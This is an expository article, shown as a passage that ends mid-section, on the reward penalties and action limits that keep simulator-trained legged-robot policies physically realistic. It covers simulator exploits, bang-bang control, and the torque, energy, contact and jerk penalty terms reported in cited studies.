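# Reward penalties and action constraints that keep simulator-trained robot policies physically realistic

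## How robots learn in simulation and why they exploit its errors

A robot *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers often train policies with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out motions, a formula scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards the motions that scored well. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that this method needs a very large number of trials, which is why researchers commonly train walking robots in a physics simulator and then move the finished policy to the hardware.

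Every simulator has errors, and training can settle on a motion that scores well only because of one, such as a rapid shaking of the legs that no real motor could follow. Such behaviour is called a *simulator exploit*, and it fails or does harm on the real robot. Designers guard against exploits with *penalty terms*, quantities such as squared torque that they multiply by a weight and subtract from the score at every step. They also restrict the commands that a policy can send.

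### The training loop and the motor controller

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, used a typical set-up to train a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to trot and gallop. At each control step, the policy receives the body's tilt, its rate of rotation and the angles of the eight motors, and outputs a desired pose for each leg. The simulator, Bullet, calculates the forces from the motors, gravity and the ground, and moves the simulated robot forward by a small time step. The reward for that step is the distance the body has moved in the desired direction, minus a penalty for energy use. This repeats until 1,000 steps have passed or the body tilts by more than 0.5 radians. The learning algorithm then changes the network so that commands followed by high reward become more likely, and a new round begins. The *task return* is the total reward for the task itself, before any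 penalties.

A policy seldom sets motor torque directly. Its command is usually a target angle for each joint, and a simple *PD controller* (for "proportional-derivative") turns the target into a torque:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's current angle and q̇ is its velocity. The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. The constants k_p and k_d, called gains, set the joint's stiffness and damping. Jitter in the target angle makes the torque jitter too, because any sudden jump in the target immediately produces a jump in torque k_p times as large.

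Learning also tends to start with jitter. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the humanoid maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, describes how training software draws random target angles to discover useful motions. On lighter robots, the random targets cause a high-frequency stutter that soon becomes a series of very quick steps, and from these the robot learns to stand and walk. The motion then has to be slowed down.

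Running the trained policy on hardware is called *sim-to-real transfer*, and the transfer is "zero-shot" if no further training follows. In the dominant approach, as Morgenstein and colleagues describe it, engineers measure the robot, adjust the simulator to match, train the policy, deploy it zero-shot, and then compare simulated with real motion to refine the simulator for the next attempt.

### What simulators leave out

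Motors are among the largest sources of error. In most simulators, a motor delivers torque immediately and in exact proportion to the command. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), real motors lag behind their commands, gears add play and further delay, and the battery's voltage drops under load, so the robot has the least spare torque when it accelerates hardest. A real motor also has limited torque and limited bandwidth, which means it follows slow commands well but fast ones poorly. When Tan and colleagues modelled the Minitaur's motors as ideal, the simulated robot walked, but the real one often sank to its feet or could not lift them. The real motors' torque levelled off at high current, unlike the simulated torque.

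Bullet's built-in position controller caused a subtler mismatch. It solved for the motor's angle and velocity at the end of the time step, but a physical PD controller can act only on current readings. With large gains, the simulated motors could stay steady while real ones oscillated.

Bullet also carried out commands and returned sensor readings with no delay. For the real Minitaur, *Sim-to-Real* reports delays of 3 milliseconds for the PD controller and typically 15 to 19 for the policy, which ran at about 150 to 200 steps a second. A command that reversed at every step would complete a full cycle in 10 to 13 milliseconds, so the robot would shake through more than one cycle before the policy received any sign of the first. Tan and colleagues say this delay causes policies that are stable in simulation to oscillate and then fail on hardware. A more recent paper on humanoids, *Sim-to-Real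 of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), likewise names motor dynamics and communication delay as the main causes of failed transfer.

Contact with the ground is also hard to compute, because it is abrupt. Early simulators put a virtual spring and damper between foot and floor. Ha and colleagues recount that the foot then sank into the floor unless the spring was very stiff and the time step very short. Newer simulators treat both bodies as rigid and cap the sideways friction force at a fixed share of the force pressing them together, but real surfaces deform, and their friction changes with sliding speed. Fluids are even harder to model. Aljalbout and colleagues list turbulence and complex flow among the phenomena that simplified models cannot fully capture, which matters for robots that swim or fly.

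During training, policies learn to exploit simulator errors that make a task easier than it is in reality. Errors that make the task harder usually only reduce performance somewhat.

### Early exploits

Researchers who bred virtual creatures by simulated evolution met the problem in the 1990s. This method copies and varies the highest-scoring designs instead of adjusting a network, but it also selects for the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts. Karl Sims, whose block-bodied creatures are the best known, wanted them to swim. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that velocity stays constant within each time step. The resulting errors are small for slow movement but accumulate for fast movement, and some creatures gained free energy by quickly twitching small body parts, which let them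 swim at impossible speeds. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots that shrank to a few cells, because their simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. In one long step, a cell could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cell out, and the robots used these pushes to vibrate across the floor.

Another early exploit relied on numerical overflow instead of shaking. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as very gentle.

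Sims and Cheney's group repaired their simulators with changes such as more damping at the ground and a minimum body size. Such repairs work once someone has noticed the exploit and traced its cause. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), Sylvain Koos and colleagues used the name "reality gap" for the general pattern in 2010 and proposed that the fittest solutions in simulation often depend on poorly simulated phenomena.

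### Why ideal motors lead to bang-bang control

Violent commands appear even in a simulator without bugs. Control that switches between the two extremes of a command, and never uses the values between, is called *bang-bang control*. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace its appearance in trained policies to a classical result in control theory. Suppose the robot's state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)·a, where the command a lies between −1 and +1, and suppose the aim is to collect as much reward as possible minus a cost c(a) for the command. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every best possible trajectory must satisfy, then requires the command at each moment to maximize

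λ·a − c(a)

where λ measures how much a slightly larger command now would add to the reward still to come.

If commands carry no penalty, this expression is linear in a, so its maximum is at one end of the range. The best command is +1 when λ is positive and −1 when λ is negative, even when λ is close to zero. Each time λ changes sign, the command jumps from one extreme to the other. An ideal motor makes that switch instantly and without wear, but a real motor lags behind the command and wears out sooner.

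If the penalty is the size of the command, |a|, the best command is zero when λ, the benefit per unit of command, is between −1 and +1, and at one of its limits otherwise. This pattern is called bang-off-bang. With a squared penalty, a², the best command is λ/2, up to the limits, so it grows smoothly with the benefit. This is one reason to square the quantities in penalty terms.

Seyde and colleagues tested the theory on a standard set of simulated tasks by replacing the usual policy output, which can take any value in the range, with one that could take only the two extremes. Across four learning algorithms, the restricted policies generally did about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies had mostly ended up at the extremes anyway, notably on tasks with simulated walkers and quadrupeds. Penalties on the squared command and on changes between steps made commands smaller and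 smoother, but the quadruped scored lower on its original task and was only slightly more robust to simulated sensor faults. Where rewards were rare, ordinary policies with a command penalty stopped exploring and scored nothing, because doing little was the surest way to avoid the penalty.

### Simulated return as real return plus error

Bang-bang control is one instance of something more general. For any policy, let R be its task return on the real robot and S its task return in simulation. Call the difference E = S − R the simulator's error for that policy. Then

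S = R + E

Training looks for the highest S, and a point of error raises S exactly as much as a point of real performance. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Real return R | Simulator error E | Simulated return S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 8 | +4 | 12 |

Training picks C. It scores 12 in simulation and 8 on the robot, and the designer never gets A. Had the error for C been −4, it would have done no harm at all. In general, if P is the policy with the highest simulated return and Q is the best one in reality, then S(P) ≥ S(Q), and rearranging gives

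E(P) − E(Q) ≥ R(Q) − R(P)

Whenever the policy chosen by training in simulation performs worse on the real robot than the best policy would, the simulator's error favours the chosen policy over the best one by at least that difference in performance.

A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk, because training does not sample policies evenly. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies for the four-legged ANYmal D robot inside several learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. Singh then ran the policies in a conventional physics model, which stood in for the real robot. In the learned simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model. The recording contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of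 failure, and training had led the policies into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that walked. Better short-range prediction did not prevent failures either. Singh adapted a working learned simulator to the physics model in 18 versions. All of them predicted the physics model's motion better than the original simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

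Errors need not lean in any direction for the trouble to arise. Take two policies that both truly earn 10, and let the simulator misjudge each by +2 or −2 at the toss of a coin. Each simulated score is right on average, but the higher of the two is 12 three times out of four and 8 once, which averages 11. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this surplus the *simulation optimization bias*. They treat the uncertain physical quantities ξ, such as friction and delay, as random, draw n simulators and train a policy with parameters θ on its average return Ĵₙ(θ) over them. The bias is

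b = E_ξ[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where J(θ, ξ) is the return in one simulator and E_ξ stands for the average over the random draws. The first term is the score that training reports on average, and the second is the best score that any single policy could really average across all possible simulators. The bias is never negative, and it tends to shrink as n grows. The definition assumes, though, that reality is one more draw from the same family. If every simulator in the family has an instant motor, that shared error stays however many the designer draws.

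### What a penalty has to do

Now subtract a penalty term, a weight w times some cost K that differs from policy to policy. Training picks the highest R + E − wK, and the exploit C loses to A only if

w [K(C) − K(A)] > [E(C) − E(A)] − [R(A) − R(C)]

The right-hand side is C's lead in simulation, here 4 − 2 = 2. Since the lead and the weight are both positive, K(C) must be larger than K(A). This is the condition to ask of any penalty: it contains an exploit only if its cost rises where the simulator's error favours the policy. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the weight must also be right. Suppose the costs are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 5 for C:

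| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Training picks | Its real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.25 | 8.75 | 9.5 | C | 8 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 | A | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7.75 | 8.25 | 4.5 | B | 9 |

Penalty weights between about 0.57 and 1 give the best policy. Lower weights leave the exploit in place, and higher weights select policy B, whose only advantage is that it takes less effort to run.

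If C's penalty were only 1.5, the same as A's, C would keep its two-point lead over A at every weight. A weight above 3 would put B ahead of C, but A would still not come first. A physical penalty can easily fail in this way. Violent shaking takes a lot of torque, so a torque penalty discourages it. But a motion that exploits too little simulated drag may take less torque than a realistic one, and the penalty would then favour it.

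Ideally, the penalty would be the simulator's error itself. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learned simulators, shows that if some known quantity u is at least as large as the simulator's prediction error in every state and for every command, then subtracting a suitable multiple of u from each reward gives a simulated return that never exceeds the real one. A policy then can't score well through error alone. Squared torque carries no such guarantee, but designers use it because they expect it to be high where their simulator is wrong.

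Penalties based on estimated simulator error can also fail. Singh rebuilt one learned simulator with five predictors and penalized policies wherever their predictions differed. One resulting policy stood still, and another fell in every episode. In a separate simulator, the penalty exceeded any reward available for walking. Training shortened the simulated episodes from 228 steps to one, because ending immediately kept the total penalty smallest.

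This resembles *regularization*, which penalizes a model for complexity so that it does not fit chance patterns in its data. Muratore and colleagues (2019) treat the simulation optimization bias as this kind of overfitting. In their example, a catapult passenger who may be on either Mars or Venus must choose one spring setting based on a few earlier visits. If too many of those visits were to Venus, the setting suits Venus too well, and more visits would correct it. But if a simulator wrongly assumes that motors respond instantly, more trials will not correct the error, and testing on new episodes in the same simulator will not reveal it, because the error is the same every time. A general preference for small, smooth commands protects the robot only to the extent that the simulator's errors happen to involve large, abrupt commands.

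### Measuring the robot and varying the simulator

Designers almost always combine penalties with work on the simulator. *System identification* means measuring the real robot to set the simulator's parameters, which makes the error E smaller. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart, weighed its pieces and measured the friction in its motors. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes measuring how much torque each motor of the Booster T1 humanoid can deliver at each speed, then taking the simulator's limits from the bend in that curve. For the knee, the limits were 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians a second. A policy trained within those limits cannot learn to rely on torque that the knee does not have. But measurement only helps with effects that the simulator represents. Muratore and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that a simulator with very accurately identified parameters is still an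 approximation.

*Domain randomization* means training across many simulators with varied friction, mass, delays and other parameters, so that the policy has to do well on average. For each training episode, *Sim-to-Real* drew the robot's mass from 80–120% of the measured value, its inertia from 50–150%, and the floor's friction coefficient from 0.5–1.25. A policy therefore gains little from a trick that works at only one value of friction. The idea predates deep learning. In 1995, Nick Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what Muratore and colleagues consider arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. The drawback is that a policy that must cope with every variant becomes cautious and performs less well on the real robot. Morgenstein and colleagues report that developers have moved away from heavy randomization towards more careful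 measurement.

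## Penalties on torque, energy, joint limits and foot contact

Measurement and randomization leave some simulator errors in place, and designers address many of these with penalty terms, often a long list of them. For example, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) used five rewards and 14 penalties in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* to train a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.

Researchers rarely remove these penalties one at a time. For several, the only evidence of what happens without the penalty is a remark about earlier training runs.

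### Torque, joint motion and mechanical power

A standard penalty on effort adds up the squared torques of all the joints:

Σ τ_j²

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and its windings heat up with the square of the current, so the sum of squared torques roughly tracks the heat that the motors produce. Penalising this sum also discourages large torques, which real motors often cannot deliver. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a weight of 0.0005 for a Go1 that runs at up to 3.1 metres a second while avoiding obstacles. A joint that produces 20 newton-metres then reduces the reward by 0.2 per step, which is small next to the reward of up to 10 for running fast. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also chose 0.0005, but applied it to the size of the torque instead of its square.

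Neither paper tests a policy that lacks only the torque penalty. When effort is not penalized at all, commands tend to jump between their extremes, as the bang-bang experiments showed. As a side effect, the torque penalty penalizes a robot for holding up its own weight, which the simulator may model quite accurately.

Mechanical power avoids this side effect. It is torque times joint velocity, so a robot that stands still pays nothing:

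Σ |τ_j q̇_j|

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, use this form. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, leave out the absolute value and use a weight of 0.04. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* does the same for the humanoid TOCABI, with a weight of 0.0004. Without the absolute value, the energy a joint absorbs while braking cancels the energy it used to speed up. A leg that shook in the air without friction would then incur no energy penalty on average, although a real motor recovers only part of its braking energy. A foot that taps the ground loses energy at every impact, so both forms penalize tapping. When Fu and colleagues removed their energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet at high frequency. They warn that such motion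 can burn out the joint motors and does not transfer to the real robot.

Two further terms penalize joint velocity and joint acceleration:

Σ q̇_j²  and  Σ q̈_j²

He and colleagues penalize joint velocity to prevent aggressive motions that could damage the robot, and joint acceleration to reduce jerky ones. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz give the size of the joint velocity a weight of 0.015. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) gives squared joint acceleration a weight of only 0.00000025, because the accelerations are so large.

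These penalties differ in how strongly they act on shaking. Suppose a joint moves back and forth as A sin(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω is 2π times its frequency. A stride might swing the joint by 0.4 radians twice a second, and a shake by 0.05 radians ten times a second. The shake is then an eighth as large and five times as fast. For a leg that moves freely in the air, where torque only has to accelerate it, the average costs compare as follows:

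| Penalty | Average cost is proportional to | Cost of the shake, if the stride costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared velocity | A²ω² | 0.4 |
| Mechanical power (absolute value) | A²ω³ | 2.0 |
| Squared acceleration | A²ω⁴ | 9.8 |
| Squared torque | A²ω⁴ | 9.8 |

A penalty on squared velocity alone would therefore penalise the shake less than the stride. With Hu and colleagues' weight, an acceleration penalty is about 0.005 per joint at each step for the shake and about 0.0005 for the stride, so it strongly discourages the shake. A penalty on squared torque appears to distinguish the two motions equally well here, but once the foot is on the ground, the torque that supports the body can hide the difference.

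### Joint and motor limits

Some terms cost nothing until a joint comes close to a limit:

Σ max(0, |x_j| − c · x_limit)

Here x is the torque, velocity or angle of a joint, and c is the fraction of the limit at which the penalty begins. He et al. set c to 0.85 for torque, 0.90 for velocity and 0.95 for angle because they expect the simulation to be inaccurate beyond those points. All three terms have a weight of 20. Exceeding the torque threshold by one newton-metre adds the same penalty as the squared-torque term would for 100 joints producing 20 newton-metres each. The terms therefore strongly discourage the policy from exceeding the thresholds but do not restrict it below them.

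*Isaac Sim-to-Real* penalizes the number of joints at or past a limit, with a weight of 100 for angle limits and 10 for velocity limits. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz made the angle weight this large because earlier policies had reached joint limits for a single time step. Such a brief event barely changes the total reward if the weight is small, but it can drive a real robot's joint into its mechanical stop.

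### How policies gain from sliding and tapping feet

Joint limits are fixed numbers that a designer can look up. The forces between a foot and the floor are much harder to simulate accurately, because contact is abrupt and real surfaces deform. Randomization helps less with these forces than with mass or friction, because the simulator may not expose the parameters that matter. According to the TOCABI paper, designers often can't change contact softness during training.

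Simulators cap friction at a fixed share of the force pressing the foot down, so a policy can move the robot without lifting its feet. Suppose the share is 0.8. If the robot presses a foot down with 60 newtons and pulls it backwards, the floor can push the robot forwards with up to 48 newtons. If it then presses with 10 newtons while sliding the foot forwards, friction holds the robot back with only 8. This is also possible in principle on a real floor, but there the friction changes with speed and from place to place, and a dragged foot catches on edges that a flat simulated floor doesn't have.

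Early in training, policies often tap their feet in quick, short steps, which keep the feet close beneath the body, where they can easily prevent a fall. The policy is unlikely to develop longer steps unless tapping is penalized or made ineffective.

Training on uneven ground can also help prevent unrealistic gaits. To prevent unstable gaits that exploit the simulator, He and colleagues trained on a random mix of flat ground, rough ground and low blocks. Fu and colleagues tested the effect more directly. They normally trained on slightly bumpy ground, and when they switched to a perfectly flat floor but kept the energy penalty, all ten training runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits.

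### Foot slip, impact and air time

The contact terms below come from three 2026 papers. The weights are absolute values. The first five terms are penalties, and the last is a reward.

| Term | Formula | Weight | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot slip | Σ c_i × horizontal speed of foot i | 0.1 | Unitree Go2 |
| Contact power | Σ size of (F_i · v_i) | 0.015 | TOCABI |
| Impact force | max(0, force − 1,100 N)², at landing | 0.5 | TOCABI |
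| Landing speed | max(0, vertical speed − 1.5 m/s), when the foot is below 0.1 m | 2.0 | TOCABI |
| Foot force | Σ F_i² | 0.00002 | Unitree Go1 |
| Air time | Σ (t_i − 0.175 s) | 5.0 | Unitree Go1 |

In the slip term, c_i is 1 while foot i touches the ground and 0 otherwise, so the term does not penalize a foot for swinging quickly through the air. F_i is the contact force on foot i, v_i is the foot's velocity, and t_i is the time it spends in the air. Contact power is a variant of the slip term that gives a larger penalty when the foot presses harder.

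Hu and colleagues trained a Go2 without a slip penalty and with no particular task, so that the network could later serve many tasks. The simulated robot dragged its feet so severely that the policy could not transfer well to the real one. Adding penalties on slip, joint acceleration and action rate suppressed the dragging, but they added all three together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the slip penalty. The penalties also reduced the variety of motions that the robot tried. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because a robot can avoid all three by standing still. They restored the variety by steering training towards rarely visited speeds and postures. The new policies slipped slightly more, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the higher speeds.

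The slip term also fails to penalize a foot that makes tiny hops and moves forwards only while it is off the ground. The air-time reward does penalize these hops, because it is negative for any time in the air shorter than 0.175 seconds. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave it a large weight to make sure the robot lifted its feet properly, and added an equally large reward for raising them to about 8 centimetres. They also penalized contact between the ground and the thighs or calves, because the calves had scraped along the floor when earlier policies walked backwards.

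Impact terms protect the hardware and keep the motion realistic. TOCABI has a mass of 100 kilograms and weighs about 980 newtons, and its impact penalty starts at only about 1.1 times that weight. The excess is squared, so a landing 100 newtons over the threshold is penalized 100 times as much as one 10 newtons over. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalize foot force to soften contact and reduce the risk of damage. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest reference to a simulator exploit. It trains a one-legged robot to do a front flip, and its reward has a term for contact impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The term's stated purpose is to keep the policy from relying on large simulated impulses. A simulator may resolve a collision in a single time step, and an error there can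 give the robot a push that no real floor would provide.

Air-time terms are riskier than the other terms because they prescribe a way of walking. Kordos and colleagues added limits on foot air time and on the number of feet touching the ground to their own method, which already penalized energy. On rough ground, the robot reached an average difficulty level of 2.65, compared with 3.11 without the added limits, and on flat ground it used about 50% more energy for the same distance. *Agile But Safe* instead discourages time in the air, with a penalty of 20 whenever all four feet are off the ground. At its highest speed, Fu and colleagues' robot spent about half of each gait cycle in the air, which such a penalty would have discouraged.

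### The reasons designers give

He et al. are unusual in giving a reason for every term of this kind in their reward. Their system has one policy for running and another that takes over when a collision is likely, and both use the same 11 terms. The last column of the table below groups the reasons.

| Quantity penalized | Weight | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque above 85% of the limit | 20 | Large torques can lead to sim-to-real gaps | Simulation error |
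| Joint velocity above 90% of the limit | 20 | High velocities can make the simulation inaccurate | Simulation error |
| Joint angle beyond 95% of the limit | 20 | Angles near the limit can make the simulation inaccurate | Simulation error |
| Squared torque | 0.0005 | Less mechanical stress and power consumption | Hardware |
| Squared joint velocity | 0.0005 | Fewer aggressive motions that may damage the robot | Hardware |
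| Squared vertical velocity of the body | 2 | Less bouncing up and down | Style |
| Squared roll and pitch rates of the body | 0.05 | Less rocking | Style |
| Squared tilt of the body | 20 | Less tilting | Style |
| Squared joint acceleration | 0.0000002 | Less jerky motion | Style |
| Squared rate of change of the command | 0.000004 | Smoother commands | Style |
| All feet off the ground | 20 | Fewer directions in which the robot has no control, and better manoeuvrability | Control |

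Three of the 11 terms are justified by simulation error and two by wear or power consumption. Five others concern style and one concerns control. None of the 11 covers foot slip or impact. A separate penalty of 100 applies to collisions of the body and upper legs, and to sideways collisions of the feet.

These reasons are the designers' beliefs, and the table contains no tests of them. He and colleagues adapted the terms from earlier papers and their own tuning experience. A term can also have effects beyond its stated purpose. The table lists joint acceleration under style, but the comparison of the shake with the stride shows that penalizing it also suppresses motions that real motors cannot follow.

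Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *SayTap*, sort similar terms differently. In their system, a language model turns an instruction such as "trot forward slowly" into a timetable of when each foot should touch the ground, and a policy trained in simulation follows the timetable on a Unitree A1 robot. They give each of their eight reward terms a label:

| Label | Terms | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Task Reward | Forward speed; turning rate; deviation from the foot timetable | 1; 0.5; 1 |
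| Sim-to-Real | Action rate; roll and pitch rates of the body; vertical velocity of the body | 0.005; 0.05; 2 |
| Natural Motion | Collisions of thighs and calves; deviation of the hips from their default pose | 1; 0.03 |

Both papers penalize vertical velocity and roll and pitch rates with the same formulas and weights, and both build on a 2022 paper by Nikita Rudin and colleagues on training robots to walk within minutes. *Agile But Safe* says these penalties reduce oscillation, while Tang and colleagues label them "Sim-to-Real" and report that terms keeping the body stable greatly shrink the gap between simulation and reality. Under Tang and colleagues' labels, the number of terms in *Agile But Safe* that address simulation error would rise from three to six, because these penalties and its term for smooth commands would be included. Counting terms by their stated reasons is therefore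 only a rough guide to how much of a reward guards against simulator exploits.

*SayTap* also shows that a short list of penalties can be enough when the task itself rules out the common exploits. Its reward has no term for torque, energy, joint limits or foot slip, yet the policy ran on the real robot without further training. This is probably largely because the reward requires the feet to follow a contact timetable. The timetable's cycles usually last 0.48 to 0.56 seconds, so a foot that taps ten times a second breaks it and loses reward.

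The same paper shows that a penalty can conflict with the task. In a bounding gait, the front and hind legs push off in turn, so the body has to pitch and rise. Tang and colleagues switched off both body-stability penalties for this gait.

### Energy minimization and gaits

Fu and colleagues tested whether an energy penalty could replace most of the other penalties in a long list. Their reward combined a penalty for missing the target velocity, an energy penalty, and a bonus for not falling. The bonus was 20 times the target speed, which equalled the velocity penalty for standing still, so a robot that stood still received zero reward overall. Walking at the target speed gave a positive reward as long as the motors used less than 500 watts for each metre per second of speed. During training, the robot first learned to stand still and then began to walk.

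They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds and ran all three on a real A1. For comparison, they simulated a conventional controller that plans its motion with a model of the robot and follows a fixed footfall pattern.

| Target speed | Gait that appeared | Energy per metre, compared with the conventional controller | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 35% | 0.396 m/s |
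| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 53% | 0.914 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, similar to a gallop | 97% | 1.714 m/s |

The reward did not specify a footfall pattern, and the real robot's feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation. Fu and colleagues compare the robot's gaits with those of animals using the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and hip height. The robot's values of 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11 are close to those at which sheep change gait. The researchers chose the three speeds, so the match is weaker evidence than it may seem.

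They also recorded five commonly penalized quantities that were not in the reward: torque, change in torque, foot slip, joint speed and action size. All five fell during training, along with energy use, which suggests that a single energy term can partly replace the other penalties. They did not train a policy with all five penalties for comparison, so the result does not show whether each quantity fell as far as it would have with its own penalty.

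The method failed on flat ground, as described above. A single policy trained for all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. Fu and colleagues got all three gaits into one policy by first having it imitate the three separate policies. They suggest adding a penalty on impacts for rough ground, where hard landings can quickly damage the robot.

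Kordos and colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2026 with a Unitree Go2 on stairs, slopes and rough ground. They removed one part of their method at a time and trained each version 12 times. The full method penalizes power, gives the policy a map of the terrain, and cuts its reward whenever it breaks a limit on torque, joint velocity, joint acceleration, action rate or body tilt. *Cost of transport* is the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. The *violation rate* is the share of time steps in which a joint broke a limit, measured for the joint and limit with the highest share.

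| Version | Cost of transport on flat ground | Violation rate | Terrain level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.28 | 0.5% | 3.1 |
| Without the energy term | 1.18 | 0.9% | 3.7 |
| Without the limits | 1.53 | 53.4% | 2.5 |
| Without the terrain map | Walked too little to measure | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Conventional reward with many terms | 0.64 | 13.3% | 3.0 |

The energy term cut the cost of transport by 76% and changed the gait from a bound to a trot. The reduction is unsurprising, because the method penalizes almost the same quantity that the test measures. The change of gait is better evidence, since nothing in the reward specified a trot. The term hurt performance on difficult ground, where the robot without it reached a higher level. A robot with no terrain map barely walked, probably because it had no way to detect when extra effort would be worth the energy.

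The version without limits had the same energy term, yet it used more energy than the version with no energy term. Kordos and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit the simulator. An energy penalty therefore does not always prevent such exploits. Mechanical power is the product of torque and velocity, so a joint that hardly moves can produce an impossible torque with almost no penalty.

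Fu and colleagues did not explicitly limit torque or joint speed in their reward, and their policies transferred well. One likely reason is that they restricted the commands instead. Each target angle could differ from the standing pose by at most 0.15 radians for the joint that moves the leg sideways, and by at most 0.4 radians for the leg's other two joints. This helps limit torque because a PD controller produces less torque when position errors are small. Their ground was also easier, and each policy had to learn only one speed.

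The energy weight must also be chosen carefully. According to *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), policies that learn gait, balance and efficiency together are sensitive to how the reward weights these goals.

### Penalizing a motion or repairing the simulator

Correcting the simulator, instead of penalizing the motions it gets wrong, lets the policy use the full range of the hardware. The one-legged robot built by Kang and colleagues, which weighs 12.45 kilograms and stands 89 centimetres tall, needs that range to do a front flip with only a knee and an ankle.

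Many simulators limit torque and speed separately, so that a motor can deliver its full torque at its full speed. In a real motor, rotation generates a voltage that opposes the supply, and the available torque falls as speed rises. Kang and colleagues put this falling limit into the simulator and cut off any torque above it. They then compared two policies:

- The policy trained with the realistic limit completed the flip in simulation and on the real robot.
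- The policy trained with separate limits completed the flip in its own simulator. When the researchers applied the realistic limit, it rotated too slowly and landed before the flip was complete.

The second comparison ran only in simulation, so it shows that the policy depended on impossible torque, but not exactly how it would have failed on the robot.

A torque penalty would have suited this task badly. The successful policy worked close to the motor's limit during take-off, so a penalty that started at 85% of the maximum torque would have penalized effort that the flip required. Fixed thresholds can also miss combinations of torque and speed that a real motor can't deliver. A motor at 80% of its maximum torque and 85% of its maximum speed may be one such case, yet it is below both thresholds in *Agile But Safe*.

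Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also corrected their motor model by recording data from the joints of a real Go1 and training a small neural network to predict the torque its motors produce. Before they added this network, their policies had serious trouble transferring to the robot. They do not say which penalties those earlier policies were trained with, so the comparison does not show how much penalties alone could have helped.

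Rewards are harder to correct when the risk is hardware damage. In Kang and colleagues' first version, the real robot completed one flip, but an ankle gear broke on landing in the second attempt. Ordinary simulators don't model gear breakage, so a hard landing reduced the policy's reward only slightly. The reward already penalized contact impulse, but that was the wrong quantity. Two motors drive the ankle through a linkage that can redistribute the landing force, so a smaller impulse at the foot doesn't guarantee a smaller load on each gear.

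The researchers therefore estimated the load on the joints themselves:

τ_load = average of |Jᵀλ| / Δt over one control step

Here λ is the contact impulse, Δt is the simulator's time step, and the matrix J describes how the joints move the foot and is used to convert a force at the foot into joint torques. The penalty rises steeply as the load nears a set limit. Because impacts are so short, the penalty alone might not prevent occasional overloads, so the simulation also ended the episode with 50% probability when the load passed a critical value. This rule comes close to correcting the simulator itself, since it crudely models a gear breaking.

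With the new policy, the robot landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak load on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 newton-metres, and the robot completed eight flips without a failure. One broken gear and eight safe landings are a small sample, but the lower estimated load and the visible change in the landing both suggest that the softer landing protected the gear. Kang and colleagues knew to protect the gear because it had already failed in early hardware tests.

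## Penalties on jerk and abrupt actions

Penalties on torque, energy and contact apply to the robot's physical behavior, but shaking usually begins in the policy's commands. Designers therefore also penalize commands that change abruptly from one control step to the next.

### Action rate, second-order difference and jerk

Let a_t be the policy's command at control step t. The *action rate* is the change since the previous step:

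a_t − a_{t−1}

The *second-order action difference* is the change in that change:

a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}

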